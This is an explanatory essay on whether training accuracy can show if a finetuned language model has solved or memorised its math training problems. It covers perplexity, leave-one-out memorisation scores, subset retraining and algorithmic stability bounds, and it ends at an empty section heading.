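# Can accuracy during training show whether a finetuned model has solved its training problems or memorised them?

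## Background: two ways to get a training problem right

Supervised finetuning trains an existing language model further on examples of a task. For mathematics, each example pairs a problem with a worked solution, called the target trace, that ends in a final answer. With enough training, a model can answer nearly every problem in its training data correctly. It may have learned to solve problems of that kind, or it may have memorised the solutions. The number of correct answers doesn't show which happened, and researchers disagree about what does.

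### Finetuning on worked solutions

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems that many later experiments use. It has about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems, each needing two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. People wrote the problems and explained the solutions in their own words. The researchers tried to keep out problems built on a shared template, because solving a test problem that differs from a training problem only in its names and numbers is weak evidence of skill. When they finetuned a 6-billion-parameter model to output only the answer, without the written steps, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

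A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Finetuning changes the model's weights so that the tokens of the target traces become more probable. If $x$ is the problem and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of its target trace, training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

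where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The loss reaches zero only if the model predicts every token of the trace with certainty. One pass through the training data is an epoch. The learning rate, which the researcher sets in advance, controls how far each update moves the weights, and the copies of the model that the researcher saves along the way are checkpoints.

A checkpoint generates a solution by sampling one token at a time, appending each to the text until the solution is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most likely token. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, sampled at temperature 0.8, which gives different solutions on different tries, and measured the model's accuracy on each problem as the share of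 samples with a correct final answer. If seven of ten samples end in the right number, the accuracy is 0.7. Training accuracy is the average over the training problems. Test accuracy is the average over a held-out set, meaning problems with known answers that the researcher keeps out of training. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy on problems from the same source.

### A correct answer and a copied solution

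One GSM8K training problem concerns Natalia, who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. How many did she sell in total? The target trace begins "Natalia sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May" and then adds 48 and 24 to reach 72. Kang and colleagues show three answers that a model might produce:

- A correct answer in other words. It starts from the remark that May's sales were half of April's, works out 24, adds 48 and ends with 72.
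- A wrong answer. It doubles 48 to get 96 clips for April, halves that to get 48 for May, and ends with 144.
- A copied answer. It matches the target trace word for word and ends with 72.

Marking only the final number puts the reworded answer and the copied answer in the same pile. They are different evidence, though. The reworded solution suggests that the model can work through the problem, while the copied one is just what a model would output if it had stored the text and nothing else. (It is also what a good solver might write. The trace is short, and there are only so many ways to halve 48.)

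Perplexity puts a number on how close a model is to copying. For a target trace of $n$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{Perp} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a trace probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. Loosely, this is the uncertainty of picking among four equally likely tokens at each step. If more training raises the probabilities to 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, the product rises to about 0.846 and the perplexity falls to about 1.06, near its minimum of 1.

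From here on, a model copies a target trace if it gives the trace a perplexity at or below a chosen threshold. Perplexity measures probability per token, so a model can meet this definition and still rarely reproduce the whole trace exactly. At a perplexity of 1.06, a model sampling at temperature 1 would reproduce a 50-token trace exactly only about 5% of the time, because $1.06^{-50} \approx 0.05$. The other samples would differ from the trace, perhaps by a word.

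The exponent in the formula is the training loss divided by $n$. So finetuning lowers the perplexity of the target traces directly, and given enough epochs it pushes the model towards copying whether or not the model can solve the problems. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, spell out the mechanism. Let $z_t(j)$ be the model's raw score for token $j$ at position $t$, before the scores become probabilities. The gradient of the loss is

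$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_t(j)} = p_t(j) - \mathbf{1}\{j = y_t\},$$

where the last term is 1 for the token in the target trace and 0 for every other token. Training moves scores against the gradient, so it raises the score of the target token and lowers all the rest, including tokens that would begin an equally valid solution. A model that could already answer Natalia's problem in its own words gets no credit for that. Further training pulls it towards the wording in the data.

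### Equal on the training set, unequal on the test set

Kang and colleagues finetuned Llama3 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, on GSM8K many times. Four of the runs lasted six epochs on the full training set and differed only in their peak learning rate, which ranged from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $2 \times 10^{-4}$. Several of the finetuned models came close to perfect training accuracy, but their test accuracies differed widely.

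Memorisation, at least in the sense of copying, doesn't explain why the weaker models did worse than the stronger ones, because finetuned models often learn to reproduce the whole training set and still do well on new problems. Ruan and colleagues finetuned the closely related Llama-3.1-8B on MetaMathQA, a dataset derived from the problems of GSM8K and of MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark. After 20 epochs at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, the perplexity of the reference solutions in the GSM8K test set had climbed to 16, which means the model assigned them very low probability. It still answered more than 70% of the test problems correctly, with different solutions.

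Cobbe and colleagues had seen something similar in 2021. Over 100 epochs, their 6-billion-parameter model kept getting better at solving test problems in a single guess, even though its loss on the test solutions soon began to worsen. But its guesses became less varied, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few epochs and then dropped sharply.

*Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an essay on the theory behind such results, describes one way a model can both copy and solve. In "benign overfitting", a model learns the structure that its examples share and also stores the peculiarities of individual examples. It uses the shared structure on new inputs that are far from any stored example, so memorising does damage only near the stored examples.

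All this makes general claims about finetuning look premature, including the popular claim that supervised finetuning memorises while reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts, generalises. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the experiments behind this claim varied considerably in their conditions, including how long the researchers trained. These differences matter if changing the learning rate alone can turn a good run into a poor one.

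A test set may well be enough for comparing whole models. But test accuracy is an average over other problems, so it doesn't show which training problems the model can solve and which it merely recalls. A model with a test accuracy of 70% could be doing either on Natalia's problem.

### Two senses of memorisation

So far, memorisation has mostly meant copying, which concerns what a model is likely to output. Much of the literature also uses the word for dependence on having seen the example, which concerns why the model succeeds. The test is whether the model would have answered Natalia's problem correctly if that problem had been missing from its training data. The leave-one-out memorisation score measures this as the chance of a correct answer when the example is in the training data minus the chance when it is left out. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and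 colleagues (2025), classes copying as "exact" and "approximate" memorisation and dependence as "counterfactual" memorisation.

A model can reproduce text from a training document without depending on that document. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Good morning", a phrase that any competent model reproduces easily and would have learned without any one document. The same may be true of a formulaic solution to a formulaic problem, which is a reason to interpret low perplexity with care. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) loosely describes memorisation as an unusually high probability for a specific training sequence. Judging whether a probability is unusually high requires a baseline, which a fixed perplexity threshold does not provide.

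A model can also depend on a training example without copying it. For example, it might retain little from Natalia's problem except the answer, 72, and write some loose reasoning of its own before giving that answer. The target trace might then keep a fairly high perplexity, but the model would not answer correctly if the example were removed from training.

The two senses differ even more when the training data contains near-duplicates. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) notes that passages with many near-copies in the training data dominate the memorisation that researchers detect in generated text. Removing one copy of such a passage has little effect because the others remain, so its leave-one-out score is low. Similarly, if a dataset held five rewordings of Natalia's problem, a model could know the answer purely by rote and the score for each rewording would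 still be close to zero. This matters in practice because datasets like MetaMathQA derive many training problems from a smaller set of originals.

### Three senses of robustness

A model is robust if it still answers correctly when the problem or prompt changes in ways that a model able to solve the original should handle. Researchers use the term for at least three different kinds of change.

The mildest change is to use new problems from the same source. The GSM8K test set provides such problems, and so does GSM1k, a new set modelled on GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) uses GSM1k to measure overfitting.

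Another test is to keep the problem and change the prompt. Kang and colleagues took training problems and started the model's answer for it with a neutral phrase such as "First" or "We know that". These openings suit many valid solutions but differ from the target trace. A model that can solve the problem should still reach the right number, whereas a model that has only memorised the trace no longer has a familiar opening to continue from.

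The most demanding change is to problems from different sources, with their own style and subject matter.

Ruan and colleagues applied all three to two checkpoints from one run, saved after epochs 3 and 10. Perplexity on the GSM8K test solutions was about four and a half times as high at epoch 10 as at epoch 3.

| Change | Accuracy, epoch 3 | Accuracy, epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| New problems, same source (GSM8K test set) | 75.6% | 76.4% |
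| Altered prompts (GSM8K test set, average over four added openings) | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Different sources (average over six datasets) | 60.2% | 58.1% |

The later checkpoint looks marginally better on the plain test set but worse by the other two measures. These differences are small, and with about 1,000 test problems, chance alone can easily move an accuracy near 75% by a point. The drop on different sources is also uneven. One dataset of science and mathematics questions accounts for almost half of it, and the later checkpoint did better on another dataset. Still, the choice of measure affects which model a developer chooses. In a related comparison by Ruan and colleagues, epoch 9 had the best accuracy on a held-out set, while epoch 2 had the lowest perplexity. Epoch 9 was 1.3 points better on problems from the same source and 2.7 points worse on problems from elsewhere.

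Ruan and colleagues altered the prompts of test problems, for which the model has no stored solution, so their result concerns how fragile its general method is. Only altering training problems, as Kang and colleagues did, directly tests whether the model has anything beyond the stored text for a given example.

### Three views on how to tell

There are three competing views on how to tell whether a model has solved a training problem or memorised it. The first is to retrain the model without that problem and check whether it still gets the answer, which is the comparison behind the leave-one-out score. The second is to use the record of a single training run to measure how accurate the model was on the problem before it began to copy the target trace. This is called pre-memorisation accuracy. The third is to ignore the training history and test the finished model on altered problems, because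 a model that can solve the original should still succeed when recall no longer works.

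## The case for retraining: would the model have solved it unseen?

Whether a finetuned model needed Natalia's problem in its training data depends on how it would have done on that problem if trained without it. Supporters of retraining conclude that someone has to retrain the model without the problem. The finished model's output isn't enough, since solving and recall can produce the same text.

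Even when a model reproduces a long text word for word, which it is very unlikely to do by chance, it may not have needed that text in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained language models from scratch and collected 50-token sequences that a model could complete exactly when given the first half. They then deleted those sequences from the training data and trained again. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Some had near-copies elsewhere in the data, some overlapped with other documents in shorter fragments, and some followed a pattern, such as counting, that any competent model could continue. Before the retraining, these sequences looked just like the ones that the model could complete only because it had trained on them.

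The point is even stronger for mathematics. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) observe in *How much do language models memorize?* that a language model can give the sum of two numbers without having seen that sum.

### Feldman's score

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave the idea a formal definition. Let $S$ be a dataset of $n$ examples, $(x_i, y_i)$ one of them, $A$ the training procedure and $h$ the model it produces. The leave-one-out memorisation score is

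$$\mathrm{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i) = y_i],$$

where $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without example $i$. Both terms are probabilities because training is partly random. Two runs on the same data can take the examples in a different order, for instance, and end with different models. Feldman had classifiers in mind, so $y_i$ is a label such as "bus". For a word problem, $y_i$ can be the final answer.

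Some invented numbers show how the score behaves. "Correct" here means matching the answer in the training data, even if that answer is wrong.

| Training example | Correct when trained with it | Correct when trained without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: Natalia's problem | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Rare: the only problem about compound interest | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| Mislabelled: Natalia's problem with the answer misprinted as 74 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.94 |

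Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when its score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. By that standard, the model memorised the compound interest problem and the misprint but not the original Natalia problem, which it would nearly always have solved without training on it.

The compound interest problem and the misprint get similar scores, although a developer would want the model to learn from the first and ignore the second. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticise current frameworks for grouping atypical examples with erroneous ones in this way. Feldman in effect replies that a training procedure faces the same difficulty, because a single unusual example often doesn't provide enough information to distinguish a rare case from a mistake.

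A low score is also ambiguous, since it can mean either that the model would have succeeded without the example or that it fails even with it. Here the finetuned model already answers the problems correctly, which rules out the second possibility, so the score is close to one minus the chance of success without the example.

### What the scores add up to

Averaging the score over all $n$ examples gives

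$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]}_{\text{training accuracy}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]}_{\text{leave-one-out accuracy}}.$$

The first sum is the expected training accuracy. The second is the expected leave-one-out accuracy, which uses each example to test models that never trained on it. So the average score is training accuracy minus leave-one-out accuracy, for any dataset and any training procedure.

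Getting from there to the generalisation gap takes one assumption, that the examples are independent draws from a single source. For a model trained on the other $n-1$ examples, example $i$ is then just another new problem from that source. On average over datasets, leave-one-out accuracy therefore equals the test accuracy of a model trained on $n-1$ examples. Feldman notes that the difference between training on $n-1$ and on $n$ examples is typically negligible, so the average score estimates the generalisation gap. (Feldman states the identity with error rates instead of accuracies, and the printed lemma has the two error rates in the wrong order. The lemma after it has the sign right.)

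If training accuracy is 99% and leave-one-out accuracy is 75%, the average score is 0.24. Across 7,500 problems, that average could come from 1,800 problems scoring 1 and the rest scoring 0, or from every problem scoring 0.24. A held-out set would give the same average with one training run, so the only reason to retrain is to get the individual scores.

There is some evidence that leave-one-out accuracy behaves like test accuracy. *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error* (2022) replaced a growing share of the labels in two image datasets with random ones and found that both accuracies changed in the same way. The experiment used kernel models, for which a formula gives the leave-one-out result without retraining.

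The independence assumption fails for a dataset of rewordings like MetaMathQA. When one rewording is left out, the others stay in the training set, so leave-one-out accuracy will be higher than accuracy on new problems. The average score will therefore understate the gap in accuracy between training problems and new ones.

### Leaving out many examples at once

Retraining once without example $i$ gives a single right or wrong answer on it, which is a noisy estimate of its score. Estimating the score with a standard error of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ runs, and doing this separately for all $n$ examples takes on the order of $n/\sigma^2$. For GSM8K's 7,500 training problems and $\sigma = 0.1$, that is around 750,000 finetuning runs.

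Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, avoided this by making each model serve as evidence about every example:

1. Draw a random subset containing 70% of the training examples.
2. Train a model on it.
3. Repeat with new random subsets until there are thousands of models.
4. For a given example, separate the models that trained on it from the models that did not.
5. Subtract the share of correct answers among the models without the example from the share among the models with it.

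Each further example requires repeating only the last two steps, which involve no training, so the total number of training runs is now on the order of $1/\sigma^2$, however large the dataset.

Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models each on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), and 2,000 on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. With 4,000 models, about 2,800 have trained on any given image and 1,200 have not. For $t$ models and subsets of size $m$, they proved that the expected squared error of an estimate is at most

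$$\frac{1}{pt} + \frac{1}{(1-p)t} + \frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}, \qquad p = \min\left(\frac{m}{n},\, 1-\frac{m}{n}\right).$$

Here $p$ is 0.3 and the last term is negligible. Taking square roots gives a typical error of at most about 0.035 with 4,000 models and 0.05 with 2,000.

The subset version estimates a slightly different quantity, though. Feldman's original score measures the effect of removing one example from the full dataset, while the subset version measures how much an example matters alongside a random 70% of the data. Larger subsets would bring the two closer but leave fewer models that had not seen each example. Feldman and Zhang chose 70% as a rough balance.

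### Memorised examples that help

Images with scores near 0 were typical of their class, while those near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored 0.3 or higher, and 18,099 of CIFAR-100's 50,000 scored above 0.25. MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples, had far fewer high-scoring images.

Feldman and Zhang then retrained without the highly memorised images. On ImageNet, removing the 32% with memorisation scores of at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. So these images contributed somewhat more to test accuracy than ordinary ones, probably because most ordinary images repeat what others already show.

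The same subtraction can measure how much a training image influences the model's accuracy on a test image. In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 0.15. They removed the training images in those pairs and retrained the model 100 times. Overall test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%.

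Part of that drop occurs because CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates. The pairs with the strongest influence were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same set. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and most of those pairs were different photographs of similar-looking things.

A high score therefore means that the model couldn't have got the example right without training on it. The model may still have learned something useful from the example. In everyday use, "memorised" also implies that the learning was rote and useless elsewhere, and showing that requires other evidence.

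### From labels to running text

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* applied the subset method to text. Instead of checking whether a model predicted the correct label, the researchers measured per-token accuracy, the share of a document's tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the true text up to that point. They used three collections (news, general web pages and Wikipedia) of about 2.1 million documents each. For each collection they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had seen any given document and about 300 had not.

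Among the news documents, an article in capital letters scored 0.65, reports of specific events tended to score in the middle, and an investment notice written to a template scored 0.04. The hardest texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them predicted them badly.

To find out how many models the method needs, the researchers split the 400 models into separate groups, ranked the documents by each group's scores, and compared the rankings. The rankings varied a good deal between groups of six, but with groups of 96 the correlation between them was already levelling off close to 1. The ordering of documents therefore appears stable at that size, though individual scores may still be somewhat off.

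These models had about 112 million parameters and started from random weights. A finetuned model starts from a pretrained one, which may already have been trained on the problem from the web. Removing Natalia's problem from the finetuning data doesn't remove it from the pretraining data. An experiment by Feldman and Zhang suggests how much this could matter. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its final layer on random subsets. The number of images scoring above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38, because the rest of the network had already learned from every image. A low score for a finetuned model might therefore mean either that it can solve the problem or that it memorised the answer during pretraining.

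### Random variation between runs

Retraining on exactly the same data can give different outputs. The usual remedy, described in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026), is to average several runs on each subset, often five or more. When the datasets differ by only one example, this random variation can easily be larger than that example's effect. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) measured how removing single MNIST images changed a model's behaviour on test images. Across 1,000 pairs of training and test images, the average p-value was 0.76, so most of the effects were indistinguishable from noise. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) detected such effects in a small network, but only in averages over a very large number of runs. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs of the small language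 model GPT-2 to measure the effect of removing 50 examples, even with starting weights and data order matched between the compared runs.

This noise is less of a problem for the memorisation score, which measures the effect of an example on the model's answer to that same example. That effect can be 0.9, whereas all three experiments measured the effect of one example on the model's behaviour elsewhere, which is usually tiny. When Feldman and Zhang compared two independent sets of 2,000 runs on CIFAR-100, the results agreed closely on which images the models had memorised and less well on weak influences between images. The noise still makes a single comparison unreliable. *TRAP* (2026) compares one model trained on half of the data with another trained on the other half. The difference is an unbiased but noisy estimate of an example's score.

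The score is an average over training runs, so it describes the training procedure rather than the one model a developer has. If half of all runs without Natalia's problem would produce a model that solves it, the score is about 0.5, and more retraining can't show whether the developer's run would have been in that half. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) raises a similar concern about expected leave-one-out scores in general, that averaging over runs may hide the variability between them.

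Morris and colleagues want a definition of memorisation that depends only on the finished model and the example. They define it by compression: a model has memorised a text to the extent that it would encode the text in fewer bits than a reference model would. This avoids retraining but still requires a baseline. In their experiments on real text, the reference was a larger model trained on a superset of the same data, so it had seen the examples too. If the reference has also memorised a text, the measure will be too low. A model trained without the text is the more natural baseline, but getting one requires retraining.

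### Near-duplicates that hide memorisation

In the news collection, near-duplicates left in the data lowered an example's score. About 38,000 documents had at least one near-duplicate, and among these the correlation between the number of near-duplicates and the score was −0.39.

With random subsets, the size of this effect depends on the size of the subset. If seeing any one of the five rewordings of Natalia's problem is enough for a model to know the answer by rote, strict leave-one-out retraining gives each rewording a score of 0. With 70% subsets, a model that lacks one rewording also lacks the other four only about 0.8% of the time ($0.3^4$), so the score is about 0.01. With 25% subsets, this happens about 32% of the time ($0.75^4$), so the score is about 0.32.

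A better remedy is to leave out all the related problems too. In MetaMathQA, a researcher could remove every problem that comes from the same original. Where the originals are unknown, the researcher has to decide how similar two problems must be to count as related. When Liu and colleagues also removed passages that shared shorter fragments with the deleted sequences, the share of those sequences that the retrained model could still complete fell from about 40% to about 1%. They found no single length of overlap that correctly identifies which passages to remove.

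In mathematics, a filter can also remove too much. One broad enough to catch every disguised copy of Natalia's problem might also delete every other problem about halving a quantity and adding the result. If the retrained model then failed, it could be because it had no examples from which to learn the method.

### A label score applied to a worked solution

A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but for a worked solution a researcher has to choose whether to score the final number or the wording. Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023), in *Memorisation Cartography*, use machine translation to show that this choice matters. For each of five language pairs, they trained 40 models on random halves of a million sentence pairs. Their main score used the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the reference translation, which is one divided by its perplexity. They also tried a score based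 on BLEU, which measures the overlap between the reference and the model's own translation.

The token probability and BLEU versions of the score were each fairly reliable. Scores from one set of 20 models correlated with scores from the other 20 at 0.94 for token probability and 0.84 for BLEU. The two versions agreed much less with each other, with a rank correlation of 0.54 on the English–Dutch data. They did agree well on performance with the example (0.89) and without it (0.80), but taking the difference between those two performance measures removes much of what the versions have in common.

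The same thing could happen with Natalia's problem. Suppose models trained on it give the target trace a perplexity of 1.06, models trained without it give the trace a perplexity of 2, and both nearly always answer 72. Memorisation is then close to 0 when scored by final answer, but $1/1.06 - 1/2 \approx 0.44$ when scored by token probability. The models trained on the problem learned the trace's wording from it, but would nearly always have solved it without that training. The final answer is therefore the better measure of whether a model can solve its training problems.

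Scoring by final answer still doesn't show what the model learned from the compound interest problem in the earlier table. A model that fails without that example and succeeds with it may have stored one number, or it may have learned how compound interest works. The score is 0.82 either way. A bare image label offers little to learn except the association between image and name, but a worked solution is meant to teach a method. Retraining shows that the model needed the example, but finding out what it learned would require changing the numbers in the problem.

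Searches of arXiv found no study from 2025 or 2026 that computes leave-one-out or subset-retraining scores for a finetuned reasoning model. The closest is *Beyond Compression* (2026), which deliberately overfitted mathematical models by finetuning them on 200 problems for 10 and 20 epochs, then compared their behaviour on those problems and on 200 unseen ones. One test gave the model the first 40% of a problem followed by "The final answer is:", and another gave the full problem but forbade reasoning. Comparing seen problems with different, unseen ones can reveal memorisation in the group as a whole, but it can't give a score for each problem. Such scores matter because the outputs of a single checkpoint included both verbatim recitation and ordinary problem-solving.

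## What stability theory proves about generalisation

Retraining measures how much a model's answer to Natalia's problem depends on having trained on that problem. Learning theorists use the same dependence to prove that if no single example makes much difference to the result of a training procedure, accuracy on the training problems must be close to accuracy on new ones. A developer whose procedure met that condition could trust training accuracy without retraining, but a procedure that fits every training problem usually doesn't meet it.

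### Two definitions of stability

Algorithmic stability is how little a training procedure's result changes when one training example is removed or replaced. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, defined several versions, of which uniform stability is the strictest. Let $\ell(h, z)$ be the loss of model $h$ on an example $z$, with values between 0 and $M$. A training procedure $A$ has uniform stability $\beta$ if

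$$|\ell(A(S), z) - \ell(A(S^{\setminus i}), z)| \le \beta$$

for every dataset $S$ of $n$ examples, every $i$ and every possible $z$. "Every" includes datasets that nobody would collect. Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another, so a replacement changes the loss by at most $2\beta$. Below, $\gamma$ stands for the largest change that a replacement can cause.

Leave-one-out stability is an average instead of a worst case. In the version that Feldman uses, it is

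$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_S\left|\Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]\right|.$$

The difference inside the absolute value bars is the leave-one-out memorisation score, so the formula gives the average absolute score over examples and datasets. One memorised misprint among 7,500 problems hardly changes this average, but it can push uniform stability close to its worst possible value.

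### The proof by swapping one example

Stability bounds the expected generalisation gap. To prove this, let $S = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ be a randomly drawn dataset and, for each $i$, let $z_i'$ be a fresh example from the same source. Let $S^{(i)}$ be $S$ with $z_i$ replaced by $z_i'$.

- Testing $A(S^{(i)})$ on $z_i'$ means testing a model on one of its own training examples. Since $z_i$ and $z_i'$ come from the same source, averaging this loss over $i$ gives the expected training loss.
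- Testing $A(S)$ on $z_i'$ means testing a model on a new example, so here the average is the expected test loss.

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{test loss} - \text{training loss}] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(A(S), z_i') - \ell(A(S^{(i)}), z_i')\right] \le \gamma.$$

Each term compares two models on the same problem. Their training sets differ in one example, so no term can exceed $\gamma$. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, the left side is the expected generalisation gap.

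The proof assumes the examples are drawn independently from one source. It doesn't require uniform stability, because a small average change at the swapped example is enough. Uniform stability, the worst-case condition, becomes useful when the claim is about one particular dataset.

### From the average dataset to one dataset

A small gap on average over datasets could still be large for the dataset a developer has. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the dataset,

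$$\text{test loss} \le \text{training loss} + 2\beta + (4n\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The last term comes from bounding how much the gap can change when one example is swapped, which is at most $4\beta + M/n$. If a quantity depends on $n$ independent examples and each can change it by at most $c$, it typically differs from its mean by at most about $c\sqrt{n}$. For the gap, this is $4\beta\sqrt{n} + M/\sqrt{n}$. The second part is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the dataset grows. The first part shrinks only if $\beta$ falls faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, and Bousquet and Elisseeff describe the bound as tight when $\beta$ falls like $1/n$.

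For a dataset the size of GSM8K's training set ($n = 7{,}500$), with $M = 1$ and 95% confidence, the formula gives:

| Uniform stability $\beta$ | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 |
| $1/n \approx 0.00013$ | 0.071 |
| 0.001 | 0.44 |
| $1/\sqrt{n} \approx 0.012$ | 4.9 |

The high-probability bound in the last row is vacuous, because no gap can exceed 1. The swapping proof shows that the average gap in that row is at most $2\beta$, or about 0.023, so the high-probability bound was very loose.

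Later work recovered most of the loss. For losses between 0 and 1, Feldman and Vondrák (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved a bound of order $\sqrt{(\gamma + 1/n)\log(1/\delta)}$, which still shrinks when $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{n}$, though only like $n^{-1/4}$. They came close to the ordinary sampling rate of $n^{-1/2}$ in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (2019). Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, shortened the proof and strengthened the result, leaving one factor of $\log n$ on the stability term. In August 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, reported removing that factor too. The bound is now of order

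$$\gamma\log(1/\delta) + M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

so any $\gamma$ that shrinks with the dataset will do.

The new bound improves on the 2002 bound only for large datasets, because its constants are large. Dewasurendra (2026) quotes the new bound with its constants in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*. With $\beta = 0.001$, $\gamma = 2\beta$ and 95% confidence, the new bound for 7,500 examples is about 0.61, which is worse than the 2002 bound of 0.44. For a million examples, the new bound is about 0.54 and the 2002 bound is 4.9.

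There may be little room to tighten the generalisation bounds that follow from uniform stability. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, constructed stable procedures whose generalisation gap reaches the order of $\gamma + M/\sqrt{n}$ with constant probability. Dewasurendra's preprint claims a matching lower bound at nearly all confidence levels, using an artificial learner with exponentially many random features. This learner is impractical, but if the proof holds, a better guarantee must rely on more than uniform stability and a bounded loss, such as facts about the particular optimiser or data.

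### Why few small steps give stability

All these bounds take $\beta$ or $\gamma$ as given. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, derived $\gamma$ for stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on one example (or a small batch) at a time. Suppose the loss is convex in the weights, so that its surface is bowl-shaped. Let $\eta_t$ be the learning rate at step $t$ and $G$ the largest possible size of a gradient. If the learning rates are not too large for the curvature of the loss, then after $T$ steps

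$$\gamma \le \frac{2G^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t.$$

To see why, suppose two runs start from the same weights and train on datasets of $n$ examples that differ in only one. Most steps use a shared example, and on a smooth convex loss such a step can't move the two models further apart. With probability $1/n$, a step uses the example that differs. Each model then moves by at most $\eta_t G$, so the distance between them grows by at most $2\eta_t G$. Summing the expected growth over all steps bounds the expected distance, and multiplying that bound by $G$ bounds the expected difference in loss.

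Taking fewer steps and using a smaller learning rate limit how much one example can change the weights. For $E$ epochs at a constant learning rate $\eta$, with one example per step, the bound is $2G^2\eta E$. It grows in proportion to the number of epochs and does not depend on the dataset size, so collecting more data improves this guarantee only if the learning rate or the number of epochs is also reduced. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, steps on the examples that both models share bring their weights closer together, and the bound falls like $1/n$ however long training lasts.

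The loss of a neural network isn't convex. A step on a shared example can now multiply the distance between the two models by up to $1 + \eta_t s$, where $s$ limits how quickly the gradient changes from place to place, so a small difference can compound. Hardt and colleagues get around this by using the early part of the run. Until training reaches the example that differs, the two models are identical. By then the learning rate has fallen, because the theorem requires $\eta_t \le c/t$ for some constant $c$. For losses between 0 and 1, with $q = sc$,

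$$\gamma \le \frac{1 + 1/q}{n-1}\,(2cG^2)^{\frac{1}{q+1}}\,T^{\frac{q}{q+1}}.$$

If we set $2cG^2 = 1$ for illustration and train for six epochs on 7,500 problems, one per step, the bound is about 0.06 when $q = 1$. When $q = 10$, it is about 2.5, which is too large to be useful.

### Why the bounds are weak for finetuned models

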